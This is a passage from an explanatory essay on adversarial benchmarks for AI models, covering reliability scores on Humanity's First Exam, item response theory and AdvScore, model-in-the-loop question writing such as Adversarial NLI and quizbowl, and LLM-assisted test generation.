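| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 84% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 59% | 81% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 77% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 59% | 63.0% |
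| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 0.2% | 8% | 18.6% |

For the leading models, nearly all of the clustering comes from repeated failures on the same prompt. Suppose a model always fails the same sixteen of the 544 prompts, about 3%, and never fails any other. It would pass 97% of the families if those prompts filled four whole families, but only 88% if each were in a different family, which is close to what the best models achieved.

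Kelly and colleagues describe the gap between family pass@4 (at least one right answer among the sixteen) and family pass^4 as a lack of reliability. They argue that leading models rarely lack the underlying ability, since the top twelve solve 99.3% to 100% of families at least once. This seems too generous, because a model that fails one prompt every time and solves the other three still counts as having solved the family. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of single answers right, and taking the best of four tries raised this only to 97.9%, so asking again almost never helped. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model got wrong on all six tries, so "unreliable" fairly describes only the other half.

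Failures unrelated to skill also lower the score. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of its attempts. Because one refusal fails the whole family, counting refusals as correct would raise its family pass^4 from 63.0% to 67.4%.

There is no human score to compare with these. Individual people were right 90.8% of the time on the seeds used in the exam, but that figure is inflated because the same people's answers had decided which seeds to keep. Before that selection, it was 80.3%. Someone with an independent 90.8% chance of getting each answer right would have only a 21% chance of getting sixteen in a row. People's errors probably cluster too, but nobody gave them the variants or asked them to answer repeatedly. The exam therefore shows that the models are less reliable than their single-answer scores might suggest, but it can't show that they are less reliable than people at these tasks.

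### From one silly mistake to a general deficit

If a model that can prove theorems miscounts the coffee mugs in a picture, that one mistake is weak evidence that it cannot count. A model that counts correctly 999 times in 1,000 will still make about a hundred mistakes a day if people ask it to count things 100,000 times a day, and someone will post the funniest one.

The mistake is surprising mainly because people expect a model's abilities to go together as they do in humans, and anyone who can prove a theorem can count mugs. But when Kelly and colleagues compared human and model accuracy across 19 skills, they found a correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were easy for people but among the models' weakest skills. The exact figure means little, because the two groups answered different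 sets of questions and the researchers had written all of them to make models fail. Still, the result is a good reason not to infer much about a model's other abilities from a mistake that would be alarming in a person.

The families allow a more direct check. If a model fails a prompt because it lacks the skill, it should tend to fail the other three prompts in the family too, but this tendency was weak. For each of the top twelve models, in 61% to 85% of the families where it failed any prompt, it failed only one and solved the other three on all six tries. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, giving 78 wrong answers out of 108. The other three prompts together drew 11 wrong answers out of 324. Someone who saw only the variant that most models failed might have concluded that language models cannot reason about space.

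The failures on that variant were probably not bad luck, since models from different companies failed it repeatedly. The family had also passed the audit, so its answer key is probably right. The prompt therefore seems to contain some difficulty that the other three lack and that the label "spatial reasoning" doesn't capture. Overlap may be one such difficulty. In 16% of the cases where a model failed a prompt, the error involved an object that was partly hidden or overlapping another, such as keys bunched on a ring. A model may count keys perfectly when they are separate but badly when they are bunched. That would be a real deficit, but a narrower one than "cannot count", and a team could test for it with pairs of pictures that differ only in whether the objects overlap.

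A broader claim needs a pattern across many families, and errors in visual perception form one. Kelly and colleagues used a language model as a judge, and it attributed 73% of wrong answers to errors in perceiving the image, mostly misjudged positions or directions (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). A different judge model gave a nearly identical share. Only 58% of the prompts include an image, so prompts with images drew wrong answers at least about twice as often as prompts without. Extra reasoning also helped much less on vision tasks. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low cut its family pass^4 from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks.

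This is good evidence that many current models are worse at vision than at reasoning, though the pattern doesn't hold equally for all of them. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2% on vision, slightly above its 88.9% on reasoning and language but below its 98.3% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks. The size of the visual deficit also depends on how hard the writers worked to find failures in each area, because a prompt was included only if some model failed it.

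### What shock value leaves out

Mistakes that shock people are useful for finding what other benchmarks fail to test. People expect a model to do well partly because of its impressive scores on difficult tests, so a mistake that shocks them is likely to be one they could not have predicted from those scores.

It has an obvious drawback as a rule for choosing items, because it favours mistakes that no sensible person would make and can exclude those that people make too. For example, a tired parent might also overlook a correction at the bottom of a long school message. Reviewers could reasonably reject an item that tests for this mistake because it lacks shock value, although the mistake matters more to a family waiting at a bus stop than one about the colours of letters in a neon sign. Mistakes that only an expert would notice fail the relatability criterion, and those that take a paragraph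 to explain fail the simplicity criterion.

The later checks narrowed the exam further. Three of the 23 skills have no families left: structural analogy, inductive and probabilistic reasoning, and temporal arithmetic, which means calculating with dates and clock times. Humanity's First Exam therefore does not test whether a model can work out when a coach leaves, even if some models still get this wrong. Spatial reasoning in pictures and described scenes has 17 families and logical deduction has two, so spatial reasoning has more than eight times the weight of logical deduction in the average over all families.

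Part of this imbalance may come from the human check. People solved 84% of the vision seeds but 76% or 77% of the mathematics and reasoning seeds. Requiring three of four people to succeed will therefore tend to remove more mathematics and reasoning seeds, leaving an exam that leans towards vision, where the models are weakest. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the exam is not a uniform sample of everyday queries.

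As Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, Google is now inviting the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong, through a contest on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions. The contest runs until 15 December 2026 and offers $50,000 worth of merchandise as prizes, and the winning entries should help shape later versions of the exam. A crowd will probably think of situations that a small team would not. But people will submit the kinds of failure they notice and enjoy reporting, so the organisers will probably have to ask specifically for temporal arithmetic if they want it back in the exam.

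## Writing questions that a model gets wrong and people get right

People who enter a contest like Google's need to know what counts as a successful question. Researchers call such a question an adversarial item, but they define the term in at least three ways, and the definitions differ mainly in what they require of people.

### Three definitions of an adversarial item

The loosest definition counts any question that a given model gets wrong. The makers of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, rejected any question that an AI could answer at the time (University of Sydney, 2026). When the exam came out in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and OpenAI's o1 scored 8%. Most people would do badly on it too, because its makers wanted a test "at the frontier of human knowledge" (*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, 2026).

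Applying this rule takes only one run of a model, but a faulty item easily satisfies it. If somebody had entered 8:15 as the answer to the invented question about the school coach, every model that correctly worked out 7:55 would be marked wrong.

A stricter definition also requires people to get the question right. Kiela and colleagues adopted it for Dynabench, their platform for writing questions against live models. The definition doesn't specify which people must answer, how many, or how often they must be right. Under the rules of Humanity's First Exam, a question that each model solves 95% of the time still has a 64% chance of passing the model filter. If only half of all people can solve it, there is a 31% chance that at least three of the four human testers will succeed. The question therefore has a 20% chance of meeting both conditions, even though models are far better at it than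 people.

Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, call a question adversarial if skilled people are more likely than skilled models to answer it correctly. They estimate those probabilities using item response theory, a method from psychological and educational testing.

### Item response theory

Two pupils who each get half of their questions right may differ a great deal in ability if one of them sat a harder paper. Item response theory allows for this by giving every test-taker a skill, β, and every question a difficulty, θ, on the same scale. In the simplest version, the probability of a correct answer depends only on the gap between them:

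p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β − θ))).

When skill equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. On a question with difficulty 0.5, a reader with skill 1.5 has a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or 73%, and a model with skill 0 has a probability of 1/(1 + e^0.5), or 38%. The reader's probability is 35 percentage points higher.

A program estimates skill and difficulty, which nobody observes directly, from a record of who answered which questions correctly. It looks for the values that make this record most probable. If even strong test-takers miss a question, its estimated difficulty goes up. Someone who answers many difficult questions correctly gets a higher estimated skill than someone who answers the same number of easy ones. Only the differences between skill and difficulty matter, so adding 1 to every skill and every difficulty doesn't change how probable the record is.

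This one-parameter version assumes that skill helps equally on every question. Sung and colleagues use a two-parameter version, which multiplies the gap by a discrimination value, γ. Their example of a question with low discrimination is "What is a capital of Georgia?", which could mean Atlanta or Tbilisi. Knowing more geography doesn't help anyone guess which one the writer meant, so γ is close to zero and everyone's probability is close to 50%. In the worked example, a γ of 2 would raise the reader's probability to 88% and lower the model's to 27%.

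### How AdvScore uses it

AdvScore starts with the people whose skill is above the human average and the models whose skill is above the model average. It takes the mean skill of each group and calculates the difference between their probabilities of answering a question correctly. This margin, μ, is positive when people do better. The full score for a question is

μ × (1 + κ) / (1 + δ),

where κ is a bonus for discrimination and δ is a penalty for ambiguity. Sung and colleagues define κ through an integral over all possible skill levels, but for positive γ the integral works out to γ itself, so κ is simply 1 − e^(−γ). The penalty δ is the average spread in the predicted probabilities of the most skilled people. In the worked example, μ is 0.35 and γ is 1, which makes κ 0.63. If δ is 0.05, the question scores 0.55. A dataset's AdvScore is the average over its questions.

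The penalty has little effect on a question like the one about Georgia. When γ is near zero, every expert's predicted probability is near 50%, so there is little spread to penalise. The question still scores near zero, but only because the margin between people and models is also near zero.

A more serious limitation is that AdvScore places people and models on a single skill scale. Whichever group has the higher average skill, skilled people or skilled models, gets a higher probability of answering correctly on every question with positive γ. The method therefore can't identify questions that people find easier in a dataset where models are generally better. Sung and colleagues report that every question in their dataset had a positive score, but this follows almost automatically once people have the higher average skill. AdvScore seems useful for describing a whole dataset, but much less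 useful for choosing which questions to include.

They applied it to four datasets, using ten models released between 2020 and 2024. Their abstract reports 9,347 human responses in total, but the paper later reports 10,391 for one dataset alone.

| Dataset | Kind of question | Margin (μ) | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | Trivia written against models in 2023 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | Quizbowl questions from *Trick Me If You Can* | 0.09 | 0.13 |
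| FM2 | True or false claims | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | General knowledge in two steps | −0.12 | −0.21 |

Sung and colleagues also calculated the scores year by year, adding models as they came out. TrickMe had the highest score in 2020, but its score fell sharply over the next four years. FM2 and Bamboogle have had negative scores since 2022, so by this definition they are no longer adversarial. The score of AdvQA, which the team had collected itself, fell least. When one AdvQA question asked for the president of the country that the second letter of BRICS stands for, GPT-4 answered "Russia".

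AdvQA had some advantages in this comparison. It was the team's newest set, and the team gave prizes to the writers whose questions had the highest AdvScores. An editor and expert players had cut the set from 399 questions to 182 by removing weak ones.

The results also depend on which people answered. For Bamboogle, 165 crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, answered the questions. When asked who directed the highest-grossing film, one replied "No idea", while GPT-4 correctly named James Cameron. A team of film enthusiasts might have reversed that result. Bamboogle's negative score is good evidence that models overtook these crowdworkers, but weaker evidence that they overtook people who know the subject.

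### Writing against a live model

In model-in-the-loop writing, the writer sees a model's answer to each draft question and revises it until the model answers incorrectly. *Adversarial NLI* used this procedure for inference questions like those in SNLI, but with longer passages.

The writer sees a passage and one of three labels (definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither), and types a statement that fits the label. The page immediately shows the probability the model assigns to each label. If the model predicts the intended label, the writer tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. If it predicts another label, the writer explains why the model might have failed, and the task ends.

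In one passage, a goose ran onto a rugby pitch during a match and the crowd chanted its name. The writer had to produce a statement that was definitely correct, and wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. The model answered "neither". The writer suspected that the word "believed" had made the statement seem uncertain.

Other people then check the label. If two of them agree with the writer, the item counts as a confirmed model error. If the two disagree, a third person decides. The team paid a bonus only for confirmed errors. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar project that paid writers $0.75 for five questions and another $0.15 for each one the model got wrong, so a writer who succeeded every time doubled the fee.

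The adversary model was BERT in the first of the three rounds and a group of models based on RoBERTa, a more powerful successor, in the other two.

| Round | Apparent errors (share of all statements) | Confirmed errors (share of all statements) | Tries per passage | Time per confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 | 3 min 19 s |
| 2 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 | 5 min 55 s |
| 3 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 6.4 | 4 min 44 s |

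Writers needed five or six statements per confirmed error in round 1 and about twelve in rounds 2 and 3. The increase is probably due to better models, but the limit on tries, raised from five to ten, may also have contributed by letting writers who never succeeded with a passage add more failed attempts to the total.

Checkers confirmed 62% of the apparent model errors in round 1, but only 49% in each of the next two rounds. If a writer mislabels a statement and the model answers correctly, the page marks the model wrong and the writer seems to have succeeded. Paying writers as soon as the model disagrees with them, before any check, would therefore reward bad labels as well as good questions.

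The test sets contain only confirmed errors. BERT scored 0% on the first one because it had already answered every item in it wrong. A RoBERTa model with the same inference training scored 47.6%, compared with about 33% for guessing. Both results fit the loosest definition of an adversarial item, which is relative to one particular model.

Even scores above chance are hard to interpret on the later rounds. After training on all the available data, RoBERTa scored 48.9% on the second test set, while a version given the statements without the passages scored 46.3%. *Adversarial NLI* attributes this small difference to the difficulty of the test. That may be right, but the difference also means that a score in the high forties shows very little ability to read the passages.

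### What the work costs and who decides that a model failed

On Dynabench, writers can ask the platform to highlight the words that most influenced the model's answer. In the platform's sentiment task, people wrote more varied sentences when they edited a real review than when they wrote from scratch.

Kiela and colleagues report confirmed error rates between 33% and 44% for their first four tasks. The 33% rate is for inference, where nearly all the examples came from *Adversarial NLI*, which had an overall rate of 9.5%. The two figures almost certainly measure different things, so neither reliably predicts how often writers will succeed in another project.

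Kiela and colleagues estimate that each example in *Adversarial NLI* cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI, two ordinary inference datasets. They expect the cost to rise as models improve, because writers will need more attempts to fool them, but argue that it could be worthwhile if the benchmark lasts longer.

Skilled writers may need much more time. For *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) wrote 100 questions on Dynabench. All three had postgraduate training in linguistics and language processing. The platform credited them with 45 valid successes. Working alone, they spent about 26 minutes on each, which would cost about $6.40 at $15 an hour. Pairs needed a combined 46 minutes and groups of three needed 74, partly because they disagreed about what would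 fool the model.

They also found that the platform sometimes scored the model's answers incorrectly. For inference, the platform only has to compare two labels. In their task, the model answered by selecting a stretch of text, and the platform counted the answer as correct if its overlap with the writer's answer scored above 40%. The score is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both answers. The model once answered "Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy" when the right answer was "A sequel to Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy". Counting every word, the score is 2 × 4/(4 + 7), or 73%, which is high enough to count as correct even though the model named the wrong film.

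The writers thought ten of the 100 questions had fooled the model, but under the platform's rule they had not. The writers learned to exploit the model's tendency to give short answers. One question asked for the "full location" of a television plot. The model answered "South Pacific Ocean", but the writers wanted a mysterious island somewhere in it. A person might well give the shorter answer too, so this may not be a reading failure. Romero Diaz and colleagues admit that many of their successful questions were unnatural and probably of little use in real situations.

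### The tactics of quizbowl writers

Other projects recruited people who already enjoyed writing difficult questions. In quizbowl, a team trivia game, someone reads out a paragraph of clues, starting with the hardest, and players interrupt as soon as they know the answer. Wallace and colleagues gave quizbowl writers an interface that showed the model's top five guesses, where in the question it first got the answer right, and the words that had influenced it most. The researchers offered prizes for questions used in live matches. Writers who couldn't fool the model could submit the question anyway.

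In one example, a writer wanted a question about Johannes Brahms and began by naming Karl Ferdinand Pohl, who had shown Brahms the pieces on which Brahms based his *Variations on a Theme by Haydn*. The model identified Brahms immediately. The writer noticed that Pohl's name appeared in Brahms's Wikipedia article and replaced it with a description of Pohl's job as an archivist in Vienna. The model then answered Chopin. When a later clue gave the title of the variations, the model answered Brahms again, so the writer put the title in German, and the model got the question wrong.

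The 115 writers produced 1,213 questions, 807 of them against a search-based system and 406 against a neural network. Wallace and colleagues sorted a sample of 100 by tactic, allowing more than one per question. Paraphrasing familiar clues was the most common, at 38%. Another 26% used clues that the models had never seen, such as a critic's remark about the price of eggs in a play by Lillian Hellman. A quarter required several steps of reasoning, 15% required combining known clues, 7% misled the model about the type of answer, and 5% used logic or arithmetic. One arithmetic question asked for the number that is 150 more than the number of Spartans at Thermopylae, and the model answered with the name of the battle.

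These tactics expose different weaknesses. The Spartan question exposes a failure to work out what the question asks for. An unfamiliar fact about eggs mainly exposes a gap in what the model has read, and Wallace and colleagues say such clues are easy to add. Paraphrasing worked well against systems that relied on matching phrases, which may help explain why this dataset's AdvScore fell so much as better language models appeared.

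To check whether the questions were simply harder for everyone, Wallace and colleagues had experienced players answer 60 of them and 60 ordinary championship questions. The players got 89.7% of the adversarial questions right and 84.2% of the ordinary ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also answered the adversarial questions earlier, with 41.6% of the text still unread, compared with 28.3% for the ordinary ones.

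A leading quizbowl system had beaten a team of experts 475–200 on ordinary questions. In a live match, a human team of similar standard beat it 300–30 on questions written against the search-based system rather than this one.

Many of the difficulties also affected other models. A neural network that the writers had not targeted answered 54.1% of ordinary questions correctly, compared with 32.4% of those written against the search-based system. But questions written against a different neural network barely lowered the search-based system's accuracy, so some writers had found quirks of one type of model. Because of the 60-question check and the live matches, these results are better evidence of a real gap between people and models than a fooling rate alone.

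The people who wrote the inference items changed their tactics over time. *Adversarial NLI* classified 500 items per round and found that the share requiring numerical reasoning, often about dates and ages, fell from 38% in the first round to 10% in the third. The share requiring outside facts or further reasoning rose from 53% to 63%. Later models may have handled numbers better, but the third round also used new kinds of text, such as fiction and news, so the change can't be attributed to the models alone.

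### The randomised study

These projects had no comparable group of people writing about the same passages without a model, so they could not separate the effect of the live model from that of the writers or the subject matter. Kaushik and colleagues included such a group in a randomised study of 741 question writers. One group tried to fool BERT, another ELECTRA (a different language model), and a third wrote questions without a model. All three worked from the same pool of 10,000 short Wikipedia passages and received the same basic pay. The project took seven months and cost about $50,000, including pilot studies, and collected more than 150,000 questions.

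A fourth group checked about 20% of the questions. If at least a fifth of a writer's checked questions were faulty, the team discarded everything that person had written. A writer with one faulty question in ten could easily pass this check, so some errors probably remained.

Kaushik and colleagues then took every passage on which at least one question had fooled BERT. They compared the questions that had fooled it with an equal number picked at random from all those people had written about the same passage while trying to fool it, and with an equal number written without a model. The table gives the share of questions that each of three models answered exactly after training only on an earlier set of questions from search-engine users.

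| Model | Written without a model | Written to fool BERT, random pick | Actually fooled BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 32.5% | 29.6% | 0.0% |
| RoBERTa | 32.7% | 28.6% | 7.3% |
| ELECTRA | 32.5% | 29.6% | 7.5% |

BERT scored zero because of how the questions were chosen. Two of ELECTRA's figures are identical to BERT's, as are several others in the full results. This may be a copying error, so RoBERTa is the safer comparison.

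RoBERTa scored only four points lower on questions from people who were trying to fool BERT than on ordinary ones. Keeping only the questions that fooled BERT lowered RoBERTa's score by another 21 points. The added difficulty therefore came mostly from selection, and asking people to fool a model had a small effect by itself, at least with these crowdworkers and two or three minutes for every five questions.

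These models scored 73% to 74% on the kind of questions they had trained on, but much lower on even the ordinary crowdworker questions, which evidently differed from those of search-engine users. When Kaushik and colleagues instead trained RoBERTa on about 11,300 of the ordinary crowdworker questions, its score on the questions BERT had gotten wrong rose from 7.3% to 42.9%. Training it on questions BERT had gotten wrong gave a slightly higher score, 49.2%. So a large part of the original failure came from unfamiliarity with this style of question and answer, which ordinary examples could fix. But the questions BERT had gotten wrong were still harder, since the model trained on ordinary questions scored 74.4% on other ordinary ones.

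### What it shows about training and about testing

Kaushik and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether adversarial questions make better training data. On three existing adversarial tests, RoBERTa scored six to ten points higher after training on questions that had fooled BERT than after training on ordinary ones. But on twelve other datasets, training on ordinary questions usually worked better. BERT did significantly better with ordinary questions on nine of the twelve, and by more than ten points on six. The clearest exception was DROP, which was also collected adversarially.

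Training on a random sample of the questions written to fool a model typically worked better than training on only those that fooled it. Mixing adversarial questions with the original training data also reduced their disadvantage on many of the other datasets. Developers who train on such questions should therefore probably keep the failed attempts and add plenty of ordinary data.

These questions can still make a good test, as long as the score is read as a measure of the weakness they target. But training data should prepare a model for the whole range of questions it will meet.

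The same experiment shows that keeping only the questions that fool a model can skew a test. In samples of 1,130 questions, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 in the random pick and 50 among those that had fooled BERT. The writers could see that BERT was good at dates, so they had little reason to keep asking about them. A test made only of questions that fooled BERT would therefore contain about a third as many "when" questions as an ordinary test. It would also put BERT well behind RoBERTa, although the two were tied on ordinary questions.

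TruthfulQA, a 2021 test of common misconceptions, contains questions that some people would answer falsely, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. Its makers tried an initial set on the largest GPT-3 model and removed most of those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437 "filtered" questions. They then wrote 380 "unfiltered" questions without trying them on the model. Reporting the two groups separately helps a reader see how far the filter lowered a model's score, but the comparison is imperfect because the makers used what they had learned from the first group when writing the second. Reasonable people can also fail these questions, since many believe the misconceptions, so the claim that people get them right applies to informed people, or people with time to check, rather than to everyone.

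### Checking the human half in 2026

Kiela and colleagues pointed out that live writing is harder to use when a model produces free text, because there is no simple way to decide that the model has failed. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Last Translation Benchmark*, address this for translation by asking each contributor to write down what a good translation must get right. One contributor submitted "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record" for translation into Czech. The accompanying rule forbids "sestra", a feminine word for a nurse, because these nurses are men. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used it.

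Contributors supply the source text, their own translation and at least one such rule. The platform displays translations from up to ten systems, and a language model checks each against the rules. At least eight of the ten must fail a rule, and the contributor's translation must pass them all. A second contributor who knows both languages then reviews the example and judges whether an expert could reasonably be expected to succeed.

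Contributors needed about ten attempts per valid example. Running the models cost an average of $0.12 per accepted example, not counting the contributors' time. Contributors were not paid per question, but those with at least ten accepted examples could become co-authors. By 1 September 2026 the benchmark had 3,456 examples in 109 languages.

On a selection of 911 especially difficult text examples, the contributors' translations passed 99.8% of the time, compared with 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 31.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The human figure is high by design, because an example could be included only after its contributor's translation passed. The contributor had also written the rules the translation had to pass. No second translator attempted the same text without seeing those rules, so the 99.8% does not estimate how often a good translator would succeed.

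Zouhar and colleagues tested this concern by asking 22 bilingual annotators to rate translations of 317 examples on a scale from 0 to 100. Without the rules, they gave the human translations an average of 81.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 77.0. After reading the rules, they gave 90.8 and 68.1, so the human lead grew from about four points to nearly 23. Some annotators may have missed real errors until a rule pointed them out. Others may have given an error more weight because a rule mentioned it. The ratings can't separate these explanations, but they suggest that the gap between the best model and people looks much smaller to someone who doesn't know which errors to look for.

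The models could usually satisfy the rules when told what they were. When Zouhar and colleagues included the rules in the instructions, the average pass rate rose from 7.3% to 89.8%, though some rules practically give away the answer, such as one specifying that "babka" means a pastry. When the models had to write their own rules first, the pass rate reached only 13.0%. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to be in noticing what a text requires.

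Other recent sets have less evidence that people get the questions right. *BrainBench* (2026) contains 100 commonsense questions that its makers designed to be trivially easy for humans, but they acknowledge that they had no formal human baseline. All eight models they tested, from the Claude and GPT families, failed three of the questions on every run. Human answers matter most for those three, because the models could have failed them through a shared weakness or because the answer key is wrong.

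Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 multiple-choice trick questions and questions about everyday reasoning. The SimpleBench website once said that they outperformed every tested model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but the team has now crossed out that claim and the words "Still Surpasses" in the subtitle. The 1.8-point lead was small for a group of nine. If their scores had a standard deviation of ten points, the 95% interval for the human average would run from about 76% to 91%, so a model at 81.9% might already have matched that average.

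## Using language models to help write hard questions

Writing hard questions by hand is slow, and the model answers most of them correctly. A language model can draft hundreds of questions in a few minutes, although many will be wrong, trivial or nearly identical. Since 2021, researchers have given models more of the work, from making suggestions that a writer could ignore to producing tests that the models themselves write, solve and mark.

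### Suggestions for a human writer

In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) gave crowd workers a "generative annotation assistant". A worker reads a short Wikipedia passage and highlights an answer in it, and the assistant suggests a matching question. The worker can accept the suggestion, edit it, ask for another or ignore it. In some settings, a question-answering model then answers the question live, and the worker earns a bonus if the answer is wrong. Three other people check whether each question is valid.

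The assistant can rank the suggestions that the question-answering model did worst on first, whether or not they make sense. The worker then only has to turn a suggestion that is already hard for the model into a valid question. The table shows results for suggestions chosen this way. A success is a valid question that the model got wrong.

| Help given to the worker | Median time per question | Share of successes | Median time per success |
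|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57 s | 0.6% | 192 min |
| Live model | 62 s | 1.9% | 81 min |
| Suggestions | 56 s | 4.0% | 29 min |
| Live model and suggestions | 63 s | 4.7% | 29 min |
| The same, with an assistant trained on adversarial questions | 64 s | 6.3% | 21 min |
| The same, with suggested answers as well | 44 s | 9.5% | 11 min |

Suggestions helped more than the live model did, and adding the live model made almost no difference once workers had suggestions. The order of the suggestions mattered most. When the assistant offered its most probable questions, workers took only 38 seconds per question but fooled the model no more often than people without help. This fits the randomised study by Kaushik and colleagues, in which most of the added difficulty came from selection.

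The human check was fairly strict, since the team removed the work of anyone with less than 80% valid questions. But the checkers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.46 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect). The team used the questions as training data, so its results measure how much a model learns from them, not whether other models would also fail them.

### A person who steers and labels

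*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) describes AdaTest, a program whose users rarely write tests themselves. A test is an input with an expectation, for example that a sentiment classifier should not call "I am a racial minority" negative. The user opens a topic that contains a few tests. AdaTest shows about seven of them to GPT-3, which writes 25 to 150 more. AdaTest then runs the new tests on the model the user wants to examine and sorts them by how badly that model fails. The user reads the top few, keeps the valid ones and groups them into subtopics. The next round of suggestions builds on the tests the user kept.

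One user accepted "This is not good", which the target model correctly gave no chance of being positive. Three suggestions later, the user reached "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the target rated 94% likely to be positive. The user's judgement is essential because GPT-3 also proposes tests with the wrong expected answer. For instance, it suggested that "I'm tired of being silenced" should not count as negative.

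Ten experts used both AdaTest and CheckList, the grid-based method, in random order for eight minutes per task. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, excluding invalid tests and near-duplicates. In a second study, 24 people without technical training looked for harmless political statements that a classifier labeled toxic. They found ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as when writing by hand, but they always wrote by hand first, so practice may explain some of the gain.

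The second group had to write statements they would consider appropriate to post online, some for their own political side and some for the other. Other participants checked the statements and approved those written for the writer's own side twice as often as those written for the other side. A person who labels a model's suggestions still has to know the subject.

Ribeiro and Lundberg also ran tests built against Microsoft's sentiment classifier on Google's. Most topics revealed failures immediately. The immigration tests did not, but one round of new suggestions found some. The enlarged immigration topic also revealed no failures in Amazon's classifier until another round of suggestions was added. In that example, the topic was more reusable than the individual tests.

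*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) describes a later version, AdaTest++, which shows suggestions for new topics separately from suggestions for tests and lets the user answer "Not sure". WANLI, an inference dataset from 2022, similarly divides the work between GPT-3, which generates examples, and people, who evaluate them. Allen, He and Gadiraju (2023), in *Power-up! What Can Generative Models Do for Human Computation Workflows?*, say that training on WANLI produced more effective models, which is evidence that it is good training data but doesn't show that it is a good test.

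### An agent that searches for failures

Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively evaluating models with task elicitation*, also let a model choose which weaknesses to test. The target model first answers an existing multiple-choice test. A second model, the evaluator, receives some of the target's right and wrong answers and some of its reasoning, then proposes a possible weakness. In contract law, one proposal was that the target confuses clauses with similar wording. The evaluator writes a new question to test the proposal. A third model checks whether the question is correct, relevant and difficult, and a program rejects it if it is too similar to an earlier one. The evaluator then revises its proposal and writes another question.

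The judge rejected 40% to 70% of the proposals, depending on the subject, and the similarity check removed another 20% to 50%. If the second range is a share of the proposals the judge accepted, between 15% and 48% of all proposals survived. A set of 40 questions used about a million input tokens (word fragments), or 25,000 per question. Brown and colleagues point out that expert-written questions can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars each, but they did not have people write questions on the same subjects for comparison.

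In the human check, 20 people reviewed 20 questions based on TruthfulQA, and the majority agreed with the judge on all of them. With so few questions, the judge could still be wrong about one in seven, and the checkers agreed with one another only 71% of the time. One published question is about the shape of a falling raindrop, and its options include "like a hamburger bun" and "different shapes". Small drops are round and larger ones flatten, so a careful solver could defend either answer.

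For forecasting, the team checked whether a model's probabilities were consistent with each other, which requires no answer key. For example, if a model puts the chance of an event at 60%, and the chance of a second event given the first at 50%, it should put the chance of both at 30%. Any other answer is inconsistent, whatever happens later. Models were about twice as inconsistent on the new questions as on the original ones.

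Questions written against strong models were generally hard for weaker ones too. The exception was OpenAI's o1-mini. Forecasting questions written against it were easier for other models than questions written against much weaker models. The team suspects that o1-mini is bad at forecasting. If so, a developer who wants questions that are also hard for other models should choose a target that is strong at the specific task, not just strong overall.

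### Models that write, solve and judge

*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (Yoa, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) assigns models three roles. A "teacher" writes an easy problem, usually a short passage with one sentence that doesn't belong. An "orchestrator" checks the problem and sends it back if it is faulty. A "student" then tries to solve it. If the student fails, the problem goes into the benchmark. If the student succeeds, the orchestrator reads its explanation and tells the teacher how to make the problem subtler, and the new version goes through the same check.

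In one example, a passage about cognitive dissonance contains an out-of-place sentence about photosynthesis. The student spots it easily, so the harder version uses a sentence about social conformity instead. The new sentence is less obviously out of place, but it is also easier to argue that it belongs.

The team made four such benchmarks, each with a single model in all three roles, and tested twelve models on them. Average accuracy fell from about 77% on the initial problems to 49% on the final ones. The paper's text gives a drop of 37.3 points, but the scores in its table show an average drop of 28. Accuracy also fell for models that had no part in making the problems. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 92% to 73% on the set that GPT-4o made.

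GPT-4o answered 72% of that final set correctly, even though the set is supposed to consist of questions it failed. Two features of the procedure could explain this. If the teacher can't produce an acceptable harder version of a question, the procedure keeps the last version even though the student solved it. The student also gets only one attempt at each version, so a chance mistake counts as a failure.

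Models also rated the quality of the problems. The ratings changed considerably when the team removed the orchestrator from the GPT-4o set:

| Model rating the problems | Approved without orchestrator | Approved with orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56% | 90% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 66% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 99% | 100% |

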